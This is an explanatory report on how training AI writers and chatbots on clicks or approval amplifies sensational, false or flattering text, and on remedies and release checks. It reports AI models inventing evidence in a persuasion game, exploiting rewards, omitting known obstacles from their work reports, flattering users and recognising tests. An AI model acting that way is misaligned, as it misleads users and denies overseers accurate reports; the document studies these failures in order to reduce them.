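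The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly tastes change. If a site shows mostly teasers, its readers gradually come to like them and choose them more often, and those choices lead the model to write even more of them.

When the training set contains only winners, this process can lead to what Wei and colleagues call winner lock-in, where an output that starts with a large enough share and is close enough to users' initial preferences eventually takes over completely. Another output could have taken over from a different starting point, so the outcome does not show that people would have preferred the winner all along.

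With enough reference data, the model and its users instead reach the same final state from any starting point. However, at the setting Wei and colleagues used in their experiments for how sharply users distinguish between outputs, the proof guarantees this only if selected text makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set. The experiments stayed stable with far more selected text, so they are better evidence than the proof that a practical amount of reference data helps.

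We also don't know whether exposure makes people like a style more. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but Upworthy's readers may have tired of its headlines. If readers get bored of a familiar style, clicks could favour a new one before the old one becomes entrenched.

### What the tests on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 leave out

In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round for 20 rounds, retraining each time on 5,000 of them. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and the training set contained only winners, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent. Cats came to dominate the output when the users initially preferred cats.

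Mixing in balanced reference data worked roughly as the retraining equation predicts. When half the training data was reference data, the share of airplanes levelled off at about 50 percent, close to the 55 percent the equation gives if airplanes win every contest. With 90 percent reference data, all ten classes stayed nearly equal in share.

These experiments only weakly test the effect of changing preferences. Users started out preferring only one class, and β was only 0.01, so their preferences barely changed. Airplanes would probably have taken over even with fixed preferences, as they did in an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Ferbach and colleagues. When Wei and colleagues let preferences change faster, airplanes took over more slowly, because users' preferences at first shifted toward the model's output, which was still varied.

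In another experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded pictures that an image classifier could label with confidence. This experiment is more relevant to clicks, because the reward did not directly favour any of the ten classes. The classes' shares still diverged over the rounds, presumably because some classes are easier to recognize than others. Selecting headlines for one quality, such as being easy to understand, could similarly change which subjects a model writes about.

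The text experiment used GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, and news items in four categories. When the training set contained only winners and users preferred sports, over 90 percent of the model's output was about sports by the tenth round. Reference data again reduced the effect, but GPT-2's output didn't match the equation closely. Even when trained only on balanced reference data, the model didn't produce the four categories equally, and their shares fluctuated between rounds. The method for choosing reference data was meant to keep world news at 15 percent of the output but reached 14 percent, compared with 12 percent for balanced data.

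In these experiments, a classifier identified the class or topic, and a formula rather than people chose the winners. An airplane or a sports story is much easier to identify than an exaggerated headline, and choosing a topic is harmless in itself. The results support the basic prediction that repeated selection concentrates output and that reference data limits that concentration. They provide little evidence about how quickly a current language model trained on real reactions would become sensational or flattering.

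### Model collapse needs no selection

A model can also get worse by training on its own output even if nobody selects the text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and after many generations the output may have little variety and barely resemble the original data. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Errors also arise when the model can't represent the data exactly or training doesn't find the best fit.

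*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73 percent of the time.

Sampling alone doesn't favor any trait. Shumailov and colleagues show that if a model learns each sample perfectly and nothing else intervenes, one output eventually takes over, with a probability equal to its original share. A trait that starts at 20 percent would take over in about 20 percent of runs and disappear in the rest. Under click selection, the trait that readers reward takes over every time if its advantage is strong and constant.

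Selection also changes shares faster than random sampling does. With 50,000 headlines per round, random sampling would typically move a 20 percent share by less than 0.2 percentage points. In the example with five candidates, selection moves it by 47 points.

Reference data help with both problems, but the amounts needed may be very different. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, over several generations, each on text generated by the one before. Performance declined, but only slightly when they mixed in 10 percent of the original data in each generation. They also trained those models for twice as long, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. In the headline example, the sensational share would still rise to 92 percent with 10 percent reference data.

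A mixture of real and synthetic data that prevents collapse may still produce a worse model than real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at handling new cases.

Selection can also protect a model if it favours the right text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. They kept either all the text, a random 70 percent, or the 70 percent that another model scored highest. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

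Only the quality filter kept the structure from declining. It favoured passages that let a reader answer questions, did not contradict themselves, and kept their meaning when summarised, none of which a click on a headline measures.

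## Can the training objective be repaired?

Changing what a model is rewarded for can reduce misleading text, but no method tested has eliminated it. In one simulation, the best combination of remedies cut manipulative strategies by 60 to 72 percent but also removed more than half of the gain in persuasion. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and panels of raters, and the few live tests measured clicks or purchases.

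### Penalties and minimum standards

An operator who wants clicks but not falsehoods can write the objective in two ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the score of each false headline, then rank all the headlines by total score. The other is to set a minimum standard, or constraint, that excludes false headlines, then rank the rest by clicks.

The table shows both applied to the three headlines about the burst water main, using invented click scores. A faithful headline gets a bonus equal to the weight, which has the same effect as penalizing a false one.

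| Headline | Click score | Faithful? | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 2 | With a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Boil tap water in the eastern district until Friday" | 1.0 | Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "One district should not drink its water tonight" | 1.6 | Yes | 2.6 | **3.6** | **1.6** |
| "City water supply poisoned" | 3.0 | No | **3.0** | 3.0 | Excluded |

With a weight of 1, the false headline wins because its 1.4-point lead in clicks exceeds the 1-point penalty. Doubling the weight would make it lose, but a false headline with a 2.5-point lead on another article would still win. The constraint excludes both false headlines.

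A penalty picks the same winner as a constraint if it is larger than any possible lead in score. Chen and colleagues' headline system for Baidu caps the click score, so a large enough penalty for unfaithful headlines would work as a constraint there. Meta's chatbot training also added up weighted scores. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only on helpful replies, which would make helpfulness a constraint.

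Constraints can make training harder. If every failing text gets the same score, a model that fails often can't learn which attempts came close. A constraint also doesn't reward a model for exceeding the minimum.

A customer-support system improved when its developers replaced a gate with a graded penalty. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), the gate was an overall compliance score from a judge model. The replacement adds up specific violations, weighted by seriousness, into a severity v between 0 and 1, and uses the factor

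0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − v).

Even the worst reply has a factor of 0.4. In offline tests, the change cut the hallucination rate from 12.3 to 8.1 percent, and the share of replies that matched what the customer wanted rose from 60.5 to 70.5 percent. But the new score also covered failures the old one had missed, so better measurement may explain the improvement.

### Rewarding purchases instead of clicks

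Another repair is to replace clicks with a metric that false promises are less likely to raise. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system that writes ads to increase the share of views that lead to both a click and a conversion. Suppose 4 percent of views of a misleading ad lead to a click, and 1 percent of those clicks lead to a purchase. For an accurate ad, the rates are 2 percent and 3 percent. The misleading ad gets more clicks, but the accurate one brings 6 purchases per 10,000 views instead of 4.

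Purchases are a noisier signal than clicks because they are rarer. Detecting a 10 percent relative improvement takes about 2.7 million views per version when 6 in 10,000 views lead to a purchase, compared with about 80,000 when 2 percent of views lead to a click. Some misleading ads also lead to purchases that customers later regret.

RELATE defines the task of writing ads as maximizing conversions subject to minimum levels of quality and variety. Because this is hard to solve at scale, the training combines all three goals into a single reward. The quality part covers length, format, relevance, factual errors and risky content such as exaggerated claims. The penalty for a banned or overused phrase applies to the words that form it, while the reward for predicted conversions applies to the whole ad. In live use, RELATE raised the conversion metric by 9.19 percent compared with Baidu's previous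 system.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A constraint excludes only the falsehoods that the checking model catches. Suppose 10 percent of candidates are false and always get more clicks than true ones. The checker passes every true headline but misses one false headline in ten. With five candidates, a false headline wins on

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^5 = 4.9 percent

of articles, compared with 41 percent without the checker. With 50 candidates the share climbs back to about 39 percent, because every extra candidate is another chance for the checker to miss one.

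If the operator then retrains only on the winners and the checker's misses are random, the share of false winners falls to 2.4 percent in the next round. If the checker always misses the same kind of falsehood, such as an invented quotation, every false winner is of that kind and the model learns to write more like it. The share of false winners then rises to 22 percent in the second round and 72 percent in the third, although reference data would slow the rise.

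Checkers can also reject true headlines. Randomly rejecting one candidate in five reduces clicks only slightly, but a checker that misclassifies urgent warnings as exaggeration could remove the headline residents most need.

Some methods limit average harm instead of checking each text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains a model to maximize

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit),

where cost is a score for harm. The penalty is zero until the average cost passes the limit. If λ is at least the highest possible reward divided by ε, the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than ε. With a highest reward of 3 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 300. The experiments use a moderate λ, so the guarantee they can offer is looser.

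The method enforces the limit only on average, because enforcing it on every text would make training brittle. But an average limit still allows some harmful texts, which selection by clicks can then make more common.

### A courtroom game that rewards changed beliefs

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in one experiment. They rewarded models for changing a listener's mind. This reward has the same problem as clicks, because a false argument can be as effective as a true one.

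The team used 1,221 games from an existing dataset based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and has a list of the evidence. Another plays the juror, who knows the charge but sees only the evidence the prosecutor presents. After each of three rounds, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The fixed list makes fabrication easier to identify than in an open debate, because a witness or document that is not in the case material must have been invented.

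The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained for 100 steps on 1,121 of the games, with the reward

final belief in guilt − initial belief + 0.1 × format score.

The format score encouraged the required layout. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

The juror's belief started at either 50 percent (neutral) or 10 percent (stubborn). Before training, the smaller prosecutor model raised the stubborn juror's belief by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger one by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86 points, close to the maximum possible rise of 90.

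An automatic auditor checked the arguments for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which the team classed as misaligned. Some distort facts, for example by inventing or misquoting evidence. Others pressure the juror, for example by dictating a verdict or misstating the burden of proof. After training, the average number of different misaligned strategies per game was more than 25 percent higher, and there were more than four times as many fabrications. Against the stubborn juror, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

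In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trial took place before the First World War. Fabrications also increased in two settings the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The team analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. Logical argument was correlated with larger changes in belief, but so were misquoting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. These correlations don't show how much each strategy contributed, but they suggest that the reward gave the models little reason to prefer honest strategies.

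The game made fabrication unusually easy. According to the juror's instructions, any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had no reason to doubt the surveillance video. The size of the increase is therefore most relevant to audiences who can't check a claim or don't think to.

### Which remedies worked?

The first remedy was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. The second was clean demonstrations, 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The models learned to imitate these games before the persuasion training. The prosecutor in each game was either the same model or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The third remedy was a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game.

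The table gives the change in misaligned strategies per game against the stubborn juror. The percentages appear to be relative to the original models.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before persuasion training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own demonstrations | Before persuasion training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Before persuasion training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
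| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without a penalty, the benefits of guidance and demonstrations faded quickly once training rewarded the models for changing beliefs, though models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In some games, the model correctly identified the banned strategies in its reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway.

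The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what training rewarded, but it also made the models less persuasive. With guidance and the penalty, the change in belief grew by 27.3 percent for the smaller model and 26.0 percent for the larger one. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised these gains to 31.0 and 48.5 percent, probably because the models started with better examples of honest persuasion. Training only to change belief had produced gains of about 76 and 132 percent. If all these figures are measured from the same baseline, the best combination kept roughly 40 percent of that gain.

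The penalty still allowed a misaligned strategy if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. It also applied only once per game to each type of strategy, so invented claims after the first added no penalty. This may be one reason distortions were harder to reduce than pressure tactics. Penalizing each invented claim would test that explanation.

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, decided the penalties and carried out the final audit, so training could have favoured misconduct that this model overlooks. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on 30 games, some of them from models trained with the penalty. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the reviewers were responding to verdicts the model had already given.

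The overall pattern was similar with the larger Qwen3-14B as prosecutor, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror. No human jurors took part.

### Why better detection was not enough

A model might invent evidence because it can't tell that the evidence is missing from the list. To test this, Wei, Desai and colleagues showed the prosecutor models their own invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing the same inventions. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Some of the fabrications were therefore probably errors rather than deliberate lies.

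The team then trained the models to detect fabrications while they were learning to persuade. In the examples, invented claims averaged about 10 words and real evidence about 33, so a model could have told them apart by length alone. To prevent this, the team added copies of real evidence with one detail changed, as well as paraphrases of real evidence.

Detection became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. Training with penalties reduced that number without significantly improving detection.

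This probably happened because the two rewards applied to different tasks. The model earned one for labelling a claim correctly when asked, and could still earn the other by inventing a claim when it argued. Detection would matter more if the operator used it to reject arguments containing fabrications, but that would bring back the problem of fabrications the checker misses.

### Teaching a model why headlines win

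In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), a team at Yale, try to improve what a model learns from the same click data. They use a language model to propose explanations for why some headlines get more clicks, test the explanations, and then train a headline-writing model with the ones the tests support.

The usual method they set out to improve is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on winning and losing texts without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula as Baidu's reward model for the chance that one headline beats another, but sets each headline's score to

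r = β × ln(new probability / original probability).

Training makes winners more likely and losers less likely than they were at the start. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

*From What Works to Why It Works*, which appears to be a later version of the Yale paper, reports that on Upworthy's tests, DPO raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused a few words and stopped using many rarer ones.

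The Yale method has four steps.

1. A reasoning model looks at a small batch of headline pairs with their test results and proposes why the winners won.
2. The team tests each explanation by how much it improves generated headlines across the whole training set.
3. A search finds the set of explanations that works best together.
4. The headline writer trains on the A/B tests with those explanations as part of its input.

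The explanations include ideas such as building a story around a protagonist, giving details that matter to the audience, or leaving a curiosity gap. They influence the direction in which training moves the model, and the β in DPO limits how far it moves.

The second step is important because a language model can come up with an explanation for a result that was only chance. Sudhir's slides show two Upworthy headlines about the death penalty. The one about its cost got 19 clicks from 3,017 views, and the one about innocent people got 26 from 2,974. The slides attribute the second headline's 38 percent higher click-through rate to its framing. But if readers were equally likely to click either headline, a gap at least this large would appear about 27 percent of the time.

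The data cover 23,437 headlines, and Sudhir's team added the text of the articles. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports that about 150 people compared headlines and chose the new method's as best 44 percent of the time, while the standard model's and the original human-written ones each got around 30 percent. *From What Works to Why It Works* gives a smaller lead, 38 percent against 31.5 percent for standard fine-tuning, so the advantage seems real but its size is uncertain.

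The team also compared the new method with advice from human experts, explanations that a language model gave without seeing the data, four other ways of generating hypotheses, and a direct penalty on clickbait. None improved every measure. The new method reduced clickbait, exaggeration and repetition without targeting any of them, and its advantage was largest when training data were scarce.

These measures assess style and appeal more than accuracy. A headline can avoid the word "shocking" and still misstate the article, and a model that learns to leave curiosity gaps may withhold what readers need. The raters also compared headlines side by side, which is different from deciding whether to click on one in a feed.

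Aperstein and colleagues guide the headline model as it writes instead of changing its training. One extra model scores clickbait and steers the text away from it, while another steers toward legitimate forms of engagement. An editor can adjust the strength of each without retraining. But this method also balances two scores, so a strong enough push for engagement can outweigh the push against clickbait.

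*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) trains a model to make news more engaging while keeping an outlet's preferred editorial stance. It does this by changing features of the text that are strongly linked to polarization but matter less for engagement. Such a repair loses little engagement unless readers are clicking because of the harmful trait.

### False lessons from old logs

Many companies have years of records of what they published and how it performed, but few randomized tests. A model trained on these records can learn to use words that never caused a click, because of confounders, which are factors that affect both the text and the outcome.

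*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of rental listings. Cheaper homes get more bookings, and their listings are more likely to have "affordable" in the title. A model trained on raw booking rates might learn to put the word in the title of a luxury villa.

Suppose half the listings are cheap and half are expensive, and 10 percent of viewers book the cheap ones while 4 percent book the expensive ones. The word "affordable" appears in 80 percent of the cheap listings' titles and 10 percent of the expensive ones', but has no effect on bookings. On average, 9.3 percent of viewers book listings with the word and 5.1 percent book the rest, so the word seems to almost double bookings. An A/B test of titles with and without the word for the same home would show no difference. Comparing texts for the same article or ad, as Baidu and Meta's ad team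 did, largely avoids this problem.

Loghmani demonstrated the problem with answers from an online forum about academic life. Answers posted on Mondays got slightly higher scores, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each Monday answer and trained a small model on the result. After learning to imitate the answers, the model used "Happy" in 13.7 percent of its own, close to the one in seven expected from the calendar. DPO on the scores raised this to 21.2 percent. Training had amplified the bias in the scores, where a Monday answer beat an answer from another day only 52 percent of the time.

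Logs still contain useful information. Loghmani trained one model on Upworthy's A/B tests and another on an imitation log, made by keeping a single headline from each test. The model trained on the tests scored 0.82 at identifying winners in new tests with a clear result, and the model trained on the log scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confounding may not explain the whole gap, because the log contained only about a quarter as many headlines as the tests.

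Restricting the second model more strongly during training improved its results, because it then picked up less of the month-to-month variation in clicks. Choosing the strength from the log data alone would have made the restriction too weak, so the randomized tests were needed to find the best setting.

### Subtracting what the text did not cause

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that

outcome = effect of the text and its context + effect of the confounders + noise.

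It estimates the second term, subtracts it from the outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. In the rental example, subtracting the effect of price would remove the advantage of the word "affordable".

That effect is hard to estimate when the confounder and the text vary together. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, which changes the confounder but has no other link to the outcome. If the confounder is rental price, a local tax might be a suitable instrument, provided it raised prices without changing how hosts write titles or how many people visit the area.

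Loghmani tested the method on sports headlines with artificial outcomes. Positive wording raised a headline's score, and so did the popularity of the team in the story. In the simple version, popularity was unrelated to wording. In the harder one, popularity fell by 10.5 points for each point of positive sentiment, as if bad news drew larger crowds. Since each point of popularity added 0.1 to the score, the apparent effect of one point of sentiment was

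1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05.

Positive wording helped, but it looked slightly harmful in the raw data. The table shows how positive the generated headlines were after training; higher is better.

| Training | Simple version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Raw scores | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw scores, with popularity as an extra input | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
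| True effect of wording, plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Training on raw scores also taught the model to name popular teams more often. In the simple version, mentions of East Coast teams rose from 613 to about 1,190 in 3,000 headlines, while DeconfoundLM produced about 531.

The simulation satisfies the method's assumptions, but real data may not. The method requires the operator to know and measure the confounders, and their effect must add to the text's effect. If a major event doubled the clicks on every headline, subtracting a fixed amount would correct some headlines too much and others too little.

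A small randomized experiment can provide information missing from the logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. If people take their hardest problems to the best model, it may get worse ratings than a weaker one. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small experiment and a simulator that runs every model on the same stored requests are together enough to recover each model's true value. The large log then only makes the estimates more precise.

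Correcting for confounding does not make clicks a better goal. A false headline such as "City water supply poisoned" might cause more clicks than an accurate one, and even a perfect correction would leave that advantage in the reward.

### Costs and live tests

The methods differ in what an operator needs and how much performance it may lose.

| Repair | Main extra requirement | Effect on the target | Tested on live users? |
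|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness reward for Baidu's headlines | A checking model during training | Kept 61% of the unconstrained gain in predicted clicks | Yes |
| Quality rewards for Baidu's ads | Several quality checks and conversion data | 9.19% above the previous system | Yes |
| Penalty with guidance and demonstrations | An audit of every training game and clean examples from a stronger model | Kept roughly 40% of the gain in persuasion | No, simulated jurors |
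| Yale's tested explanations | A reasoning model and repeated trials of its explanations | Raters preferred the headlines | No, a panel of raters |
| Correction for confounding | Measured confounders and a suitable instrument | Came close to training on the true effect | No, artificial outcomes |

Computing requirements are hard to compare because the models differ in size. The courtroom experiments used four high-end Nvidia H100 processors for training and two more to run the juror and auditor. Loghmani's final training stage took two to three hours per run, but on a model with only 360 million parameters. For a company that already trains on clicks, reliable checking may cost more than the extra computing.

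The live results for Baidu's two systems show that a company can include quality in the reward and still improve its commercial metrics, but they don't measure how much false text the quality rewards prevented. Editors would need to check about 580 headlines from each version to detect a fall in false headlines from 5 to 2 percent, with 80 percent power at 5 percent significance.

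## What can stop a harmful winner from being released?

A company can stop a harmful winner by testing it for sycophancy and false claims and blocking its release if it fails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they have reduced sycophancy, but none of them appears to have published a score that would block a release. A company still needs these checks after improving its training objective, because the model can learn to exploit whatever the new reward leaves out.

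### Four checks after the A/B test

Suppose 50.3 percent of people using a new version of a chatbot return the next day, compared with 50 percent for the old version. The new version has won on engagement, but a cautious company would then run four more checks.

1. **Sycophancy test.** Both versions answer the same messages from users who hold a false belief or describe something they did wrong, and graders count how often each version endorses them.
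2. **Faithfulness test.** Both versions summarize the same documents, and a checker looks for claims that the documents don't support.
3. **Expert review.** People who know the company's rules talk to both versions without knowing which is which.
4. **Long-term comparison group.** After the release, a small random group of users keeps the old version for several months, and the company compares them with everyone else.

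| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy test | More frequent agreement with false beliefs or bad plans | Flattery that appears only after several messages or on untested subjects |
| Faithfulness test | Invented facts and figures | Accurate facts with a misleading emphasis |
| Expert review | Problems that nobody has thought to measure | Small changes, and replies to unusual users |
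| Long-term comparison group | Harm or boredom that develops over weeks | Dependence that looks like loyalty, and harm to people other than the user |

If a bandit later chooses among the new model's texts, the company also needs to check the texts that win, because readers may see far more sensational headlines than the model usually writes.

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, few of its checks could stop a launch. OpenAI later explained that the safety tests able to block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

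Even checks that can block a release offer less protection if engineers keep submitting new versions. Suppose three checks each miss a flattering version half the time, independently. One flattering version in eight will then pass all three. If engineers submit up to ten such versions and release the first that passes, the chance that they release one is 74 percent. A company can reduce this risk by requiring an explanation for each failure before anyone submits a revised version.

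### A small test is easy to pass

Many release decisions depend on whether a test finds the new version significantly worse than the old one. Under this rule, a smaller test makes release more likely because it is more likely to miss a real harm. Suppose the old version endorses a user's mistake 10 percent of the time and the new one 13 percent. Detecting that rise with 80 percent power takes about 1,770 messages per version. With 500 per version, the test would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

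A stricter rule requires evidence that the new version is not much worse. The company sets the largest increase it would accept, then releases the version only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is below that limit. With 500 messages per version and an observed rate of 10 percent for both, the interval extends to an increase of 3.7 percentage points. If the limit were 3 points, the new version would fail even though the observed rates were the same. With 1,770 messages per version, the interval would extend to about 2 points and the new version would pass.

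OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows why the choice of rule matters. This system card reports the tests and risks of an August update to ChatGPT. In one set of tests, simulated users try to draw unsafe replies from the chatbot over a long conversation. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance fell from 98.9 percent for the previous model to 96.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the models largely comparable on this test, but the share of replies that broke the policy more than tripled, from 1.1 to 3.9 percent. If violations were independent, a ten-reply conversation would contain at least one about 33 percent of the time, up from 10 percent.

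Compliance on self-harm fell from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that undesirable replies had not increased in live testing and that it would investigate the disagreement between the two results. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so violations should be much rarer in ordinary use.

The live test was better evidence than the one in April 2025, because it measured undesirable replies as well as approval. But rare failures are hard to find this way. If undesirable replies doubled from 1 to 2 in every 100,000, detecting the change would take about 2.4 million replies per version. OpenAI did not say how many replies it examined.

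Small increases can also add up over several releases. If a model endorses mistakes 10 percent of the time and each update raises that rate by one point, the rate reaches 20 percent after ten updates. Detecting the first rise takes about 14,700 messages per version, but distinguishing the tenth update from the original takes only about 200. A company should therefore keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare each new version with both that reference and the latest release.

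### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. Its longer account on May 2, 2025, added changes to testing and release. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Later system cards provide some evidence, but OpenAI wrote them itself.

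| Promise | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Include sycophancy tests in the release process | OpenAI ran them for GPT-5 in 2025, but its August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy |
| Allow behaviour problems to block a release, even when A/B results are good | GPT-6 Astra had to pass new blocking tests before internal use, but there is no clear public example of flattery blocking a release |
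| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | GPT-5's early A/B tests measured sycophancy, and later cards include long simulated conversations |
| Better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly done, with new tests of deception and of obeying restrictions |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Outsiders can't tell |
| Sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" test | Unclear |
| Announce small updates and explain their limitations | Largely done, with separate cards for updates in August and October 2026 |

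The promise to block releases is the most important one and the hardest to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before it became more widely available to the company's own staff. OpenAI added these steps mainly because of the model's ability to hack and to act on its own. The tests show that OpenAI can make behaviour a condition of release, but they don't show that it applies such a condition to flattery.

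OpenAI's promise to consider deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch did not stop it from later releasing both GPT-6.2 models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI may have judged this decline too small to block the launch, but it published no limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how it decided.

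OpenAI has done more to turn expert judgment into repeatable tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. In September 2026, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. Two weeks later, OpenAI included the benchmark in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for a smaller update.

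GPT-6 Astra's card also describes a safer use of user feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, removes identifying details and checks whether a new model repeats the error. A separate grader decides whether the new answer is correct, so a model can't pass by pleasing the user. The method can catch only the kinds of error that users notice.

### What do the sycophancy scores measure?

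OpenAI's clearest published figures on sycophancy are for GPT-5. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists them on two pages. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* covers answers to a prepared set of messages. GPT-4o scored 14.5, GPT-5's main model 5.2 and its reasoning model 4, where lower is better. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that in real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

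The live figures matter more here because they show that a company can measure flattery in the same A/B test that measures approval. But OpenAI's GPT-5 system card says the company also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. A model can learn to do well on that particular score, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

A year later, OpenAI promised in its announcement of the August 2026 update, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), that ChatGPT would offer useful corrections when simply agreeing would not help. The accompanying card has no sycophancy score to check this against. The tests of emotional reliance are related but don't measure the same thing, since a chatbot can endorse a bad business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it.

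Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had increased slightly. Measuring both is useful, and a good test also includes users who are right, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy by disagreeing with everyone.

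Google has given less detail. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) quotes Google's announcement that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy", with no figure. The benchmark areas listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card of August 2026 don't include sycophancy either, though they cover abilities such as coding and reasoning, not safety.

Scores from different companies can't be compared unless the companies use the same messages and graders. Cheng and colleagues used the same messages for all 11 models in their study. Lee reports that on ordinary requests for advice, a Llama model endorsed the user most often, in 94 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for people. Those models are now old, but the method would work equally well on new ones.

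A pass-or-fail score can also hide a gradual change. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, rated 8,830 responses from eight variants of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific any refusal was. Suppose a reply fails only at 4 or above on the sycophancy scale, and every reply moves from 1 to 3. The failure rate stays at zero, although every user gets a more flattering answer.

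Single-message tests also miss failures that emerge over several messages. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which models rejected an obvious falsehood at first but accepted it after several rounds of pressure. If a model has a 10 percent chance of giving in each time a user pushes back, a test that pushes once will find a 10 percent failure rate, but 41 percent of users who push five times will get the answer they want. The university notes that companies have made substantial changes since the study.

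Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic could largely tell tests from real use by looking at Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, though so far this difference had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 8.83 percent of tasks, compared with 0.75 percent in the original traffic. Both results are reasons to keep measuring flattery in real conversations after release, although neither shows that models hide it during tests.

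### When do long-term metrics correct short-term clicks?

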